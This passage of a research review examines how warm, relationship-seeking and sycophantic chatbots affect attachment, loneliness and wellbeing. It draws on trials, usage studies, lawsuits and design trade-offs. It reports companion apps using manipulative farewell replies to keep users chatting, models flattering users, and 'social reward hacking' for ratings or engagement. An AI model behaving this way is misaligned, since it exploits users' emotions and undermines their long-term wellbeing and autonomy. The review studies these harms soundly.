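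The wish for future companionship is probably better evidence of wanting. The researchers asked people directly what they intended to do and adjusted for the answer each person gave before the trial, and the effect of 5.83 points is clearly different from zero. But this measures only intention, and nobody recorded whether these participants later sought out AI companions.

### Attachment peaked at a moderate dose

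In this trial, the effect of friendliness on attachment rose with the dose and then fell. Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a dose of 0.5. At 1, people liked the model less and felt less attached to it. The replies were still coherent at that dose, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. A chatbot that displays a lot of emotion, or talks about a childhood it never had, may strike people as false.

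The researchers then estimated where commercial assistants fall on the same scale. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama at a dose of 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39).

So the typical assistant of 2025 was more than halfway from the unsteered Llama to the dose at which attachment peaked. Such an assistant isn't friendly enough to put people off, so their dislike of excessive friendliness would not protect them from it. A developer who increased friendliness until users objected would first pass through the dose that produced the strongest attachment.

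The position of the peak is uncertain, however. The trial tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be at 0.3 or 0.7. The comparison with commercial models is also rough, because it depends on single replies scored by another model, whereas attachment forms over many conversations. An assistant that is moderately kind in every reply might score 0.28, and so might one that is businesslike in most replies and claims to have feelings in a few, but their effects could be quite different.

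### A better mood, but no better health

Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood after conversations, but this effect shrank over the month. The models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, two scores the researchers built from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

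These intervals are narrow enough to be informative. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A month with a friendlier general-purpose model therefore had almost no effect, good or bad, on the average person's emotional health. This doesn't contradict the Therabot trial, because that trial gave people with diagnosable problems a chatbot trained for therapy and compared them with people on a waiting list.

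The average could easily hide harm to a few people, though. Suppose a friendly model lowered the emotional health of one user in 50 by half a standard deviation and didn't affect the others. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for this trial to detect. The participants were also members of the general public, paid to chat at scheduled times under supervision. The trial didn't test the effect on a lonely person who talks to a companion for three hours a night.

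People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. To find out whether personal conversations had done harm or just failed to help, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had a single session and then a month without the researchers' AI. People who debated policy for a month were better off than this group by 0.09 standard deviations, and people who discussed personal matters were no different from it. The researchers suggest that personal conversations took up time people could have spent on something more useful.

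That interpretation depends on comparing the two studies, but participants weren't randomly assigned between them, and people who commit to a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session. The result also contains a misprint, because the paper gives an estimate of 0.09 with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, and the estimate should be near the middle of the interval.

The same caution applies to claims that attachment comes from repeated use. The odds of saying goodbye to the AI were twice as high after a month as after one session. That implies rates of about 44% and 28%, so people were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month. Some of the gap may come from differences in who signed up.

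The random assignment within each study provides a stronger argument that repetition matters. A month of relationship-seeking AI raised the wish for future companionship by 5.83 points, but a single session had no significant effect (1.29 points). Timing confounds this comparison, though. The single-session group answered a month after their only conversation, while the month-long group answered on the day of their last one, when the friendly model might have been fresher in their minds.

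### Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice

Earlier in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of the same length that varied the chatbot's manner differently. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, studied 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports a trial with the same design and number of participants, describes the neutral voice as professional and the engaging one as expressive. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and could continue as long as they liked.

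The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. An early version of the paper reported differences between voice and text, but the revised version reports none.

This comparison is the closest the month-long trials come to testing a warm manner by itself, since the neutral and engaging voices differed mainly in how expressive they were. It suggests that an expressive voice doesn't have a large effect on dependence, but it could have missed a modest one. With about 327 people in each group, a simple comparison of two voices has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.22 standard deviations. If separation distress in the British trial had a standard deviation of around 30 points, which is plausible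 for a 100-point scale, its 6-point effect would be about 0.2 standard deviations. The American trial would have missed an effect of that size more than a quarter of the time, and giving a chatbot an engaging voice may well be a smaller change than making it behave like a would-be friend.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Fang and colleagues also found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it. These are correlations, even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot.

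Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot beyond the required five minutes a day, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose two people are assigned the same engaging voice. One is going through a divorce and talks to it for 40 minutes every evening, while the other is content and stops after five. If the first is lonelier at the end of the month, the chatbot might have isolated her, or the divorce might have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Heavy use could still help identify people who need support. To learn whether it is also a cause, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by limiting some participants to ten minutes a day. OpenAI's separate analysis of real ChatGPT use has the same limitation, because those users also chose how long to talk.

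### A companion app against word games

Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't test whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which some participants chatted with Replika and a comparison group played word games instead. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of this kind with 183 people and reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

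This is some evidence that companion apps are not addictive for everyone who tries them. But the trial had about 90 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small one. Replika also differs from a word game in many ways besides warmth.

In the trial, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported that it had a larger influence on their dealings with other people. This pattern did not appear among those who played word games. But the researchers couldn't randomise how human-like the chatbot seemed to each person, and someone who treats a chatbot as a friend may also be more likely to credit it with changes in their life.

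Random assignment limits all these trials because it gives chatbots to people who wouldn't have picked them, whereas most people with an AI companion went looking for one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* indicates in its full title that this difference matters, and that such support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. That shift is consistent with the British trial, where participants' wish for AI companionship increased although none of them chose their model.

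### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

The steering vector made Llama more sycophantic as well as friendlier, so some of the attachment might come from being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, tests agreement more directly. It randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. All three versions ran on GPT-4o with identical instructions about tone.

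After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people who used the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social life (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. As in the other trials, the type of AI made no difference to how people felt in general.

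The researchers think social satisfaction dropped because participants compared other people with the chatbot. Participants with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their chatbot, but the difference was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic AI. That narrower gap accounted statistically for 41% of the drop. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers couldn't randomise how understood people felt, and they had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure.

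Although the AIs shared tone instructions, the trial doesn't cleanly separate agreement from warmth. The researchers made the neutral AI by adding a second step that removed any validating or affirming language from its replies. This would remove "you were right to walk out", but could also remove "it makes sense that you're hurt", which expresses empathy. In a related experiment with 391 people, participants felt that the sycophantic AI gave them more understanding and care than the neutral one (d = 0.54). So the sycophantic AI was probably also warmer, and the trial can't show how much of the effect on advice-seeking comes from warmth.

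It does conflict with the British trial on one point. Over the three weeks, people felt slightly more understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, although neither remembered earlier conversations. In the British trial, people felt less understood over time. In Li and colleagues' exercise-coaching study, ratings of the coach's empathy also rose slightly week by week, but with 13 participants this could be chance (p = .053).

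The sycophantic AI might also affect whether people turn to others for help. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to about a problem, and then to discuss the problem with an AI. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26), and expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand (d = 0.18). The grieving woman might put off ringing her sister for these reasons. But in the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, and the effects were no stronger among those with weaker social networks.

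## Companion apps and general assistants in everyday use

In the trials so far, researchers chose the chatbot and paid people to talk to it. In everyday life, people talk to an assistant because they want to, sometimes for years, and often about things no researcher could ethically arrange, such as a bereavement or thoughts of suicide. Studies of everyday use include people whom researchers would exclude from a trial, and can reveal harms too rare to appear among 2,000 volunteers.

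Studies of everyday use usually can't show why something happened. If users of a warm companion app are lonelier than other people, the app may have isolated them, or they may have chosen it because they were already lonely. Following people over time helps somewhat. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. But a third factor, such as a divorce, could still cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

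### Many users, few emotional conversations

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on the question. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures from US surveys of adults in general, in which 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

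Conversations of this kind are still a small part of the use of general assistants. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025, of which only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. The two sets of figures are compatible because someone who asks ChatGPT about spreadsheets 50 times and about her father's death once has used it for emotional support, but in only one conversation out of 51.

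The survey covered 349 Belgians who had used chatbots for their mental health, mostly ChatGPT. Among the 73 students in the sample, more than two-thirds did so rarely and none daily. Most of their conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. Their main reason was that a chatbot is always available (63%), while almost half found it easier to talk to than a real person and a quarter mentioned good support. Forty-two had seen a therapist or were seeing one, and 35 of them had not mentioned the chatbot to the therapist. A therapist who doesn't know that a client gets reassurance from ChatGPT between sessions can't discuss whether it helps. But the students all studied applied psychology and the other participants had answered open calls, so neither group represents users in general.

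### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps attract people who feel lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that 19.5% of Replika's app-store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness also gave higher ratings (4.73 against 3.96). This fits the idea that the app relieves loneliness, but lonely people who got nothing from it may have left without writing a review.

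The researchers therefore also ran experiments. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to either the AI or a person. It didn't change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose by about 5 points among those who did nothing.

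In the experiment that bears most directly on warmth, 1,381 people each got one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. One was a caring companion called Jessie. Another was a general assistant told to be formal and stick to the task. The third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

| Chatbot | Average fall in loneliness (100-point scale) | Feeling heard (100-point scale) |
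|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.73 | 70.6 |
| Formal assistant | 2.10 | 24.9 |
| Limited assistant | −0.51 (a slight rise) | 11.5 |

This is good evidence that a caring manner can relieve loneliness for a short time. The difference between the companion and the formal assistant was 0.38 standard deviations, larger than most effects in the month-long trials. Some of that difference may come from things other than warmth. The companion had a human name and a "Jessie is writing" notice, while the assistant's messages were labelled as AI-generated. The assistant also avoided personal interaction, so people who wanted to talk about their day got little response. An ordinary polite assistant would probably do better.

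The relief doesn't seem to build up. In a further experiment, 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after each day's chat. A comparison group of 362 people only filled in the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and the gap between them didn't grow. An evening chat with Jessie may help each time but leave the person about as lonely the next day as they would have been without it. That would also explain how a month with a relationship-seeking model could improve people's mood after conversations without changing their social health.

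In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported, and 3% of them, about 30 people, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

Those 30 reports deserve to be taken seriously, because a benefit that large, even to a few people, could outweigh a lot of mild harm. But they are people's own explanations of why they felt better, and suicidal thoughts often subside for other reasons. The survey also reached only Replika users, so people the app had failed badly were less likely to be included.

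### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created, from fictional heroes to therapists and romantic partners. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adult users, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Researchers who ask only about people's main reason will therefore miss much of the companionship.

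Overall, people who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing (β = 0.27), while those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing (β = −0.48). The intensity measure covers how often people chat, how far chatting is part of their routine and how proud they are of it, so someone who enjoys using the app for fantasy role-play could score highly. Intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing among people who came mainly for other reasons, but was almost unrelated to wellbeing among those who came mainly for companionship. The gap in wellbeing between these two groups was therefore wider among intensive users. It was also wider among people who disclosed more.

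Users who disclosed the most were often in trouble. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user described being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. People in such situations would very likely report lower wellbeing than others, whatever the chatbot said to them.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. If the chatbots made up for the missing company, a small social network should have mattered less to the wellbeing of people who used them this way, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it did. Companionship from a chatbot may still have helped these people on a bad evening.

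For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used the app intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later, even after controlling for how much they had initially used it for that purpose. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the share who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%. Apparently, some people who start using the app for entertainment later use it for companionship.

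The link with wellbeing was much weaker. Intensity of use at the start didn't directly predict wellbeing a year later. The only link was indirect. People who began as heavy users tended to remain so, and heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing at that time. Through this path, each standard deviation of initial use was associated with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower, a difference too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

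The researchers suggest that chatbots reduce wellbeing by taking up time people would otherwise spend with others. Heavier users did spend less time with others in person, but the researchers measured this only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether these users began seeing people less after taking up the chatbot or already saw them less before. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and heavy users were less likely to return. The results would not show whether the heavy users who dropped out had done very badly or very well.

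### What happens when a user says goodbye

A company that earns money from subscriptions and advertising has a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether companion apps do this when a user tries to leave. In data from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, which signals that the user is about to leave. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

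The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 chats on each of six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges of small talk, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish. The abstract calls the farewells real, although they all came from simulated users. The apps had no way to distinguish these from real users, so people who say goodbye after a short chat would probably get similar replies.

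In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to the same chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each got one of six replies, chosen at random, and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A kind farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
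| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the kind farewell did, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics, because people wrote back to object. Many stayed out of politeness, and three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving. After the app "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person promised to return after eight in the evening.

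The results show that warmth is distinct from the tactics that keep users from leaving. The kind farewell wished people a calm and peaceful day without trying to keep them. The most effective tactic, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", is hardly warm and would work just as well in a cold tone. The plea not to leave sounded the most attached to the user but held people for the shortest time of the five. An assistant could therefore be as kind as the grieving woman liked and still say goodnight when she did, while a cooler one could still keep her there by hinting that it had something more to tell her.

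Users may not protect themselves against the subtler tactics. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others, most of all when the language was needy or coercive. But only 4% of people who carried on chatting after the hint reacted negatively, compared with 33% after the pretended grab. A company that relied on complaints to decide which tactics to drop would probably remove the grab and keep the hint. The experiment measured only a minute or two of extra chatting with an unfamiliar bot, so the effect of such replies on someone who hears them every night for a year is unknown.

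### ChatGPT's most emotional users

Companies don't market general assistants as friends, but the distinction between these assistants and companion apps is unclear. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Replika users and found a surprising overlap in their personalities and mental health. The relationships seem to differ in strength, however. In a study summarised by Harvard, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives.

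The largest analysis of such use comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to detect signs such as loneliness, requests for support, affection towards the assistant and pet names in more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them. The researchers focused on voice users, comparing a random sample with "power users", who had at some point been among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode.

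Even among about 6,000 power users, most signs almost never appeared in most people's conversations. They were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. This group would barely show up in averages, but it could still be large. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when the study came out, so one in a thousand would have been more than 400,000 people.

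The researchers also followed the power users over time. Most showed little change or became less emotional in their conversations, while a minority became more emotional. This is evidence against the idea that a friendly voice steadily makes everyone more attached, though some people who were becoming attached might have moved to text, which the conversation analysis left out. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether an increase came from the model or from events in the user's life.

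In a survey of 4,076 users, power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Classifiers flagged more of these people's conversations as showing affection or a search for support. This suggests that the classifiers do detect emotional use, which may be good or bad for the user.

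Reading whole conversations addresses harm more directly. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by 110 adults, excluding pure role-play. They looked for behaviour that could indicate "emotional overreliance", which is relying on an AI for comfort in a way that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. In this report's terms, that is closer to emotional dependence than to accepting wrong answers. They looked separately for signs that the relationship had done harm.

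Repeatedly asking a chatbot for comfort, or deferring to its judgement, was common among the users studied and usually came without visible harm. At least one behaviour of this kind appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but 12 conversations (10.5%) showed signs of harm. The behaviours made up only about a tenth of users' messages. Whether they did harm seemed to depend on how they combined with other things, such as distress or a lack of other support.

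Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for users in general, because people chose whether to donate their conversations. Harm is also hard to see in a transcript. A user who stops answering her sister's calls may never mention it to the chatbot. Of the 63 people whose chat histories had usable dates, half had histories spanning only a few hours, too short for much dependence to develop.

### When the assistant's personality changes

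OpenAI has twice caused a public controversy by changing ChatGPT's manner. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder. Many protested, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

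Julian De Freitas and colleagues used the switch to GPT-5 to study how people react to losing a familiar AI. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they compared the switch with a February 2023 update to Replika, which abruptly removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. They classified 54,861 posts from the two products' Reddit forums, covering the 30 days before and after each change.

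The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

This is stronger evidence about cause than a survey of users would be. The companies chose the dates, so thousands of people are unlikely to have become unhappy in the same week for unrelated reasons. But the percentages are of posts rather than people, and upset users may post far more often than contented ones. Reddit users are also probably more devoted to these products than most people.

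The reaction to GPT-5 doesn't show what people missed, because the new model was less sycophantic as well as less warm, and it differed in many other ways. Some users may have missed the warmth, while others may have missed being told they were right or just been annoyed that a familiar tool had changed. The larger rise on the Replika forum fits the app's focus on intimacy, as De Freitas suggests, but Replika's users also had no warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance.

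Distress at separation counts as a sign of emotional dependence, and *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the reactions to Replika's update as similar to withdrawal. But grief is also a normal response to losing something valued, such as a pet or a childhood home. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, since it can make people feel more secure. The danger is that a company can take the AI away or change its personality for business reasons, a risk that human friendships don't usually carry.

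### Who is most at risk

About three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that 12% of teenagers in a separate survey of 1,060 used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Character.AI reportedly has 20 million monthly users, more than half of them under 24, according to Singapore Management University.

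But the two Character.AI surveys, the loneliness experiments and the study of donated conversations all involved adults. Teenagers might be more vulnerable because they are still learning how friendships work, and a friend who never disagrees or gets bored is poor practice for that. They might also benefit more from a private place to ask embarrassing questions. The adult studies can't show which effect is larger, and their mostly small average effects shouldn't reassure anyone about a 14-year-old.

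The evidence about isolated people is more substantial but mixed. They are more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they have more loneliness for it to relieve. They also have fewer people who would notice if something went wrong. A person's expectations of relationships may matter too. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people who worried more about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as human-like. But in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, the effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks. Isolation may affect who turns to a chatbot more than how strongly the chatbot affects them.

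For people in crisis, it matters most that the chatbot responds competently. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots in which none gave an adequate response to a crisis. The review concludes that a chatbot's performance depends on whether its developers designed it with clinical care in mind. Some of the 29 may have improved since, but the test shows why the students' reports that Replika halted their suicidal thoughts don't establish that such apps are safe, because a chatbot could comfort many people with passing thoughts of suicide and still fail the few who have a plan.

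A warm manner could make that failure worse. If the grieving woman wrote one night that she wanted to be with her father, a tender reply that never mentioned a crisis line might persuade her that she had already found help, while a cold reply might send her to look for it elsewhere. No study has tested this directly, and a tender reply that did mention a crisis line might be the best of all.

### What case reports and lawsuits can show

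The most serious allegations concern deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, a mother claims that her son, Sewell Setzer III, formed an intense bond with a character on Character.AI and came to see it as a romantic partner. She says he gave up offline activities before he died by suicide at 14.

A legal complaint is one side's account, written to win a case. It can still reveal things that surveys miss, because a family may have months of messages and know how the person behaved at home. A court can also order a company to hand over internal documents about what it knew and decided. This evidence may show that a particular reply was dangerous, or that a company ignored warnings, even if nobody can prove what would have happened without the chatbot.

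Individual cases can't show how common a harm is or whether chatbots raise the overall risk. Suppose 20 million people use an app and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. About 2,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. Many would have talked to it shortly beforehand, and some of the conversations would look terrible in hindsight. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 200 more deaths a year, but nobody could tell which deaths those were by reading the transcripts. Lawsuits also wouldn't show how many deaths the app had prevented.

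Medical case reports have similar limits. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a person who developed psychosis for the first time around a period of immersive chatbot use. It also notes that direct evidence remains sparse and consists mostly of individual cases and theoretical papers. Someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot all night because of the illness, so the timing alone doesn't show which came first. A detailed report can make a mechanism plausible, for instance if the transcript shows a chatbot repeatedly agreeing with a delusion and the person acting on it. That would be a reason to worry about sycophancy in particular, since a chatbot can be gentle with a frightened person without agreeing that the neighbours are spying on him.

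### Is it really attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In December 2026, Dolan reported that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues had reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with such systems, but that the studies don't demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

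The standard for attachment or problematic use is strict. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, feels distress at separation, and uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world. Frequent use and fondness aren't enough. Problematic use requires losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet that standard by itself.

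*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that AI companions may attract unusually strong attachment, partly because they give comfort as reliably as a caring person and never reject anyone. The evidence described here supports parts of this, since talking to a companion relieves loneliness for a while and some users grieve when it changes. There is much less evidence that people use a chatbot as a secure base. The grieving woman would be using it that way if, for example, she felt more able to join a choir because she could tell the assistant about it afterwards.

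The review is more useful as a warning about loose language than as evidence that chatbots are harmless. It covers few studies, is not presented as exhaustive, and its original search records have not survived. The studies often didn't measure what was needed to establish attachment or addiction, so their failure to prove addiction doesn't show that it was absent.

Better questionnaires would help measure dependence on chatbots. Some existing ones adapt scales for social media addiction, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that others may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost without ChatGPT because it writes half his code could score much like someone who can't sleep without its company. Questionnaires could also miss a problem, since a grieving woman might fully control her chatbot use, meet no definition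 of addiction, and still speak to her sister half as often as she did before.

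## What developers could aim for

Developers have to choose a tone for their assistant, because even a curt reply has one. The evidence gives them reasons both to want warmth and to limit it. They could aim to give users as much benefit as possible while keeping overreliance, emotional dependence and unwise disclosure below set limits. A disclosure is unwise if the person would not have made it had they known who could see it and what those people might do with it.

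For a design d, with benefit B and rates of overreliance O, dependence E and unwise disclosure U, the developer would:

maximise B(d), subject to O(d) ≤ o, E(d) ≤ e and U(d) ≤ u

The small letters o, e and u stand for the limits.

Developers could set a limit on serious harm, such as 10 serious cases per 100,000 users, and not release a version that exceeds it, whatever its benefits. This can lead to a different decision from adding up the good and bad effects and picking the design with the highest total. Suppose a warmer version gives 100,000 people a slightly better evening, a benefit of 1 unit each, but makes 50 of them so dependent that they stop seeing their friends, a harm of 1,000 units each. The total is still 50,000 units in favour, so a developer who went by the total would release it, while one who applied the limit would not. Most people judge toys by a similar limit, and would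 reject a toy with a part that chokes a few children even if many others enjoyed it.

Where to set the limits depends on how much harm people are willing to accept, which evidence can't determine. Very strict limits also do harm. About 30 of the students surveyed about Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, and a rule that kept every caring chatbot off the market might seriously harm such people. The limits should also apply separately to groups such as teenagers and people who live alone, since a design can be safe for the average user and still exceed the limit for them.

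### Why users' ratings are a poor guide

Ratings are an unreliable measure of benefit, though developers are tempted to use them because they are plentiful and easy to collect. People usually rate a reply just after reading it, before they have acted on it, and they can't mark it down for an error they haven't noticed. This is how participants came to prefer an extroverted financial adviser that gave worse advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic AI more highly although it left them less willing to apologise, and the people they had quarrelled with were not asked for ratings. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* quotes Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, a harm that would take years to appear.

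A model trained on ratings learns to produce whatever earns high ratings. OpenAI blamed its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Over a long relationship, an assistant helps to shape what its user wants, but alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want, as if those wants were fixed. Socioaffective alignment concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it develops with its user. One way to fail is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses flattery, affection or other social cues to get something its training rewards, such as a high rating or a longer conversation, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing.

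Kirk's month-long trial is a mild example, since relationship-seeking models made people want AI companionship more. A company that surveyed these people afterwards would have found more demand for companions and could have described its product as a response to that demand.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe three conflicts a user may face: between comfort now and wellbeing later, between being influenced and making her own choices, and between an AI's company and human bonds. They suggest judging systems by whether they support three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (close ties with others). For the grieving woman, a developer could ask whether she is getting better at coping with bad nights, whether she makes her own decisions, and whether she still has people close to her. These are better questions than whether she liked the last reply. However, somebody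 has to judge what she needs, and a company that overrules her stated wishes on that basis is being paternalistic.

### A neutral, professional tone for everyone

An assistant that always used a neutral, professional tone, like a competent pharmacist, would avoid some of these problems. The models that Ibrahim's team trained to be cold mostly kept their accuracy, and people became less attached to relationship-avoiding models than to relationship-seeking ones. A neutral tone is also fairly easy to specify and check.

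Making an assistant less warm doesn't remove flattery. Sycophancy increased people's desire to use an adviser again at least as much with neutral wording as with warm wording. A less warm assistant also doesn't stop people from discussing their troubles, and in Kirk's trial the topic of conversation raised reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did. Users would also lose some comfort, since a formal assistant reduced loneliness by about 2 points, compared with almost 9 for a caring one.

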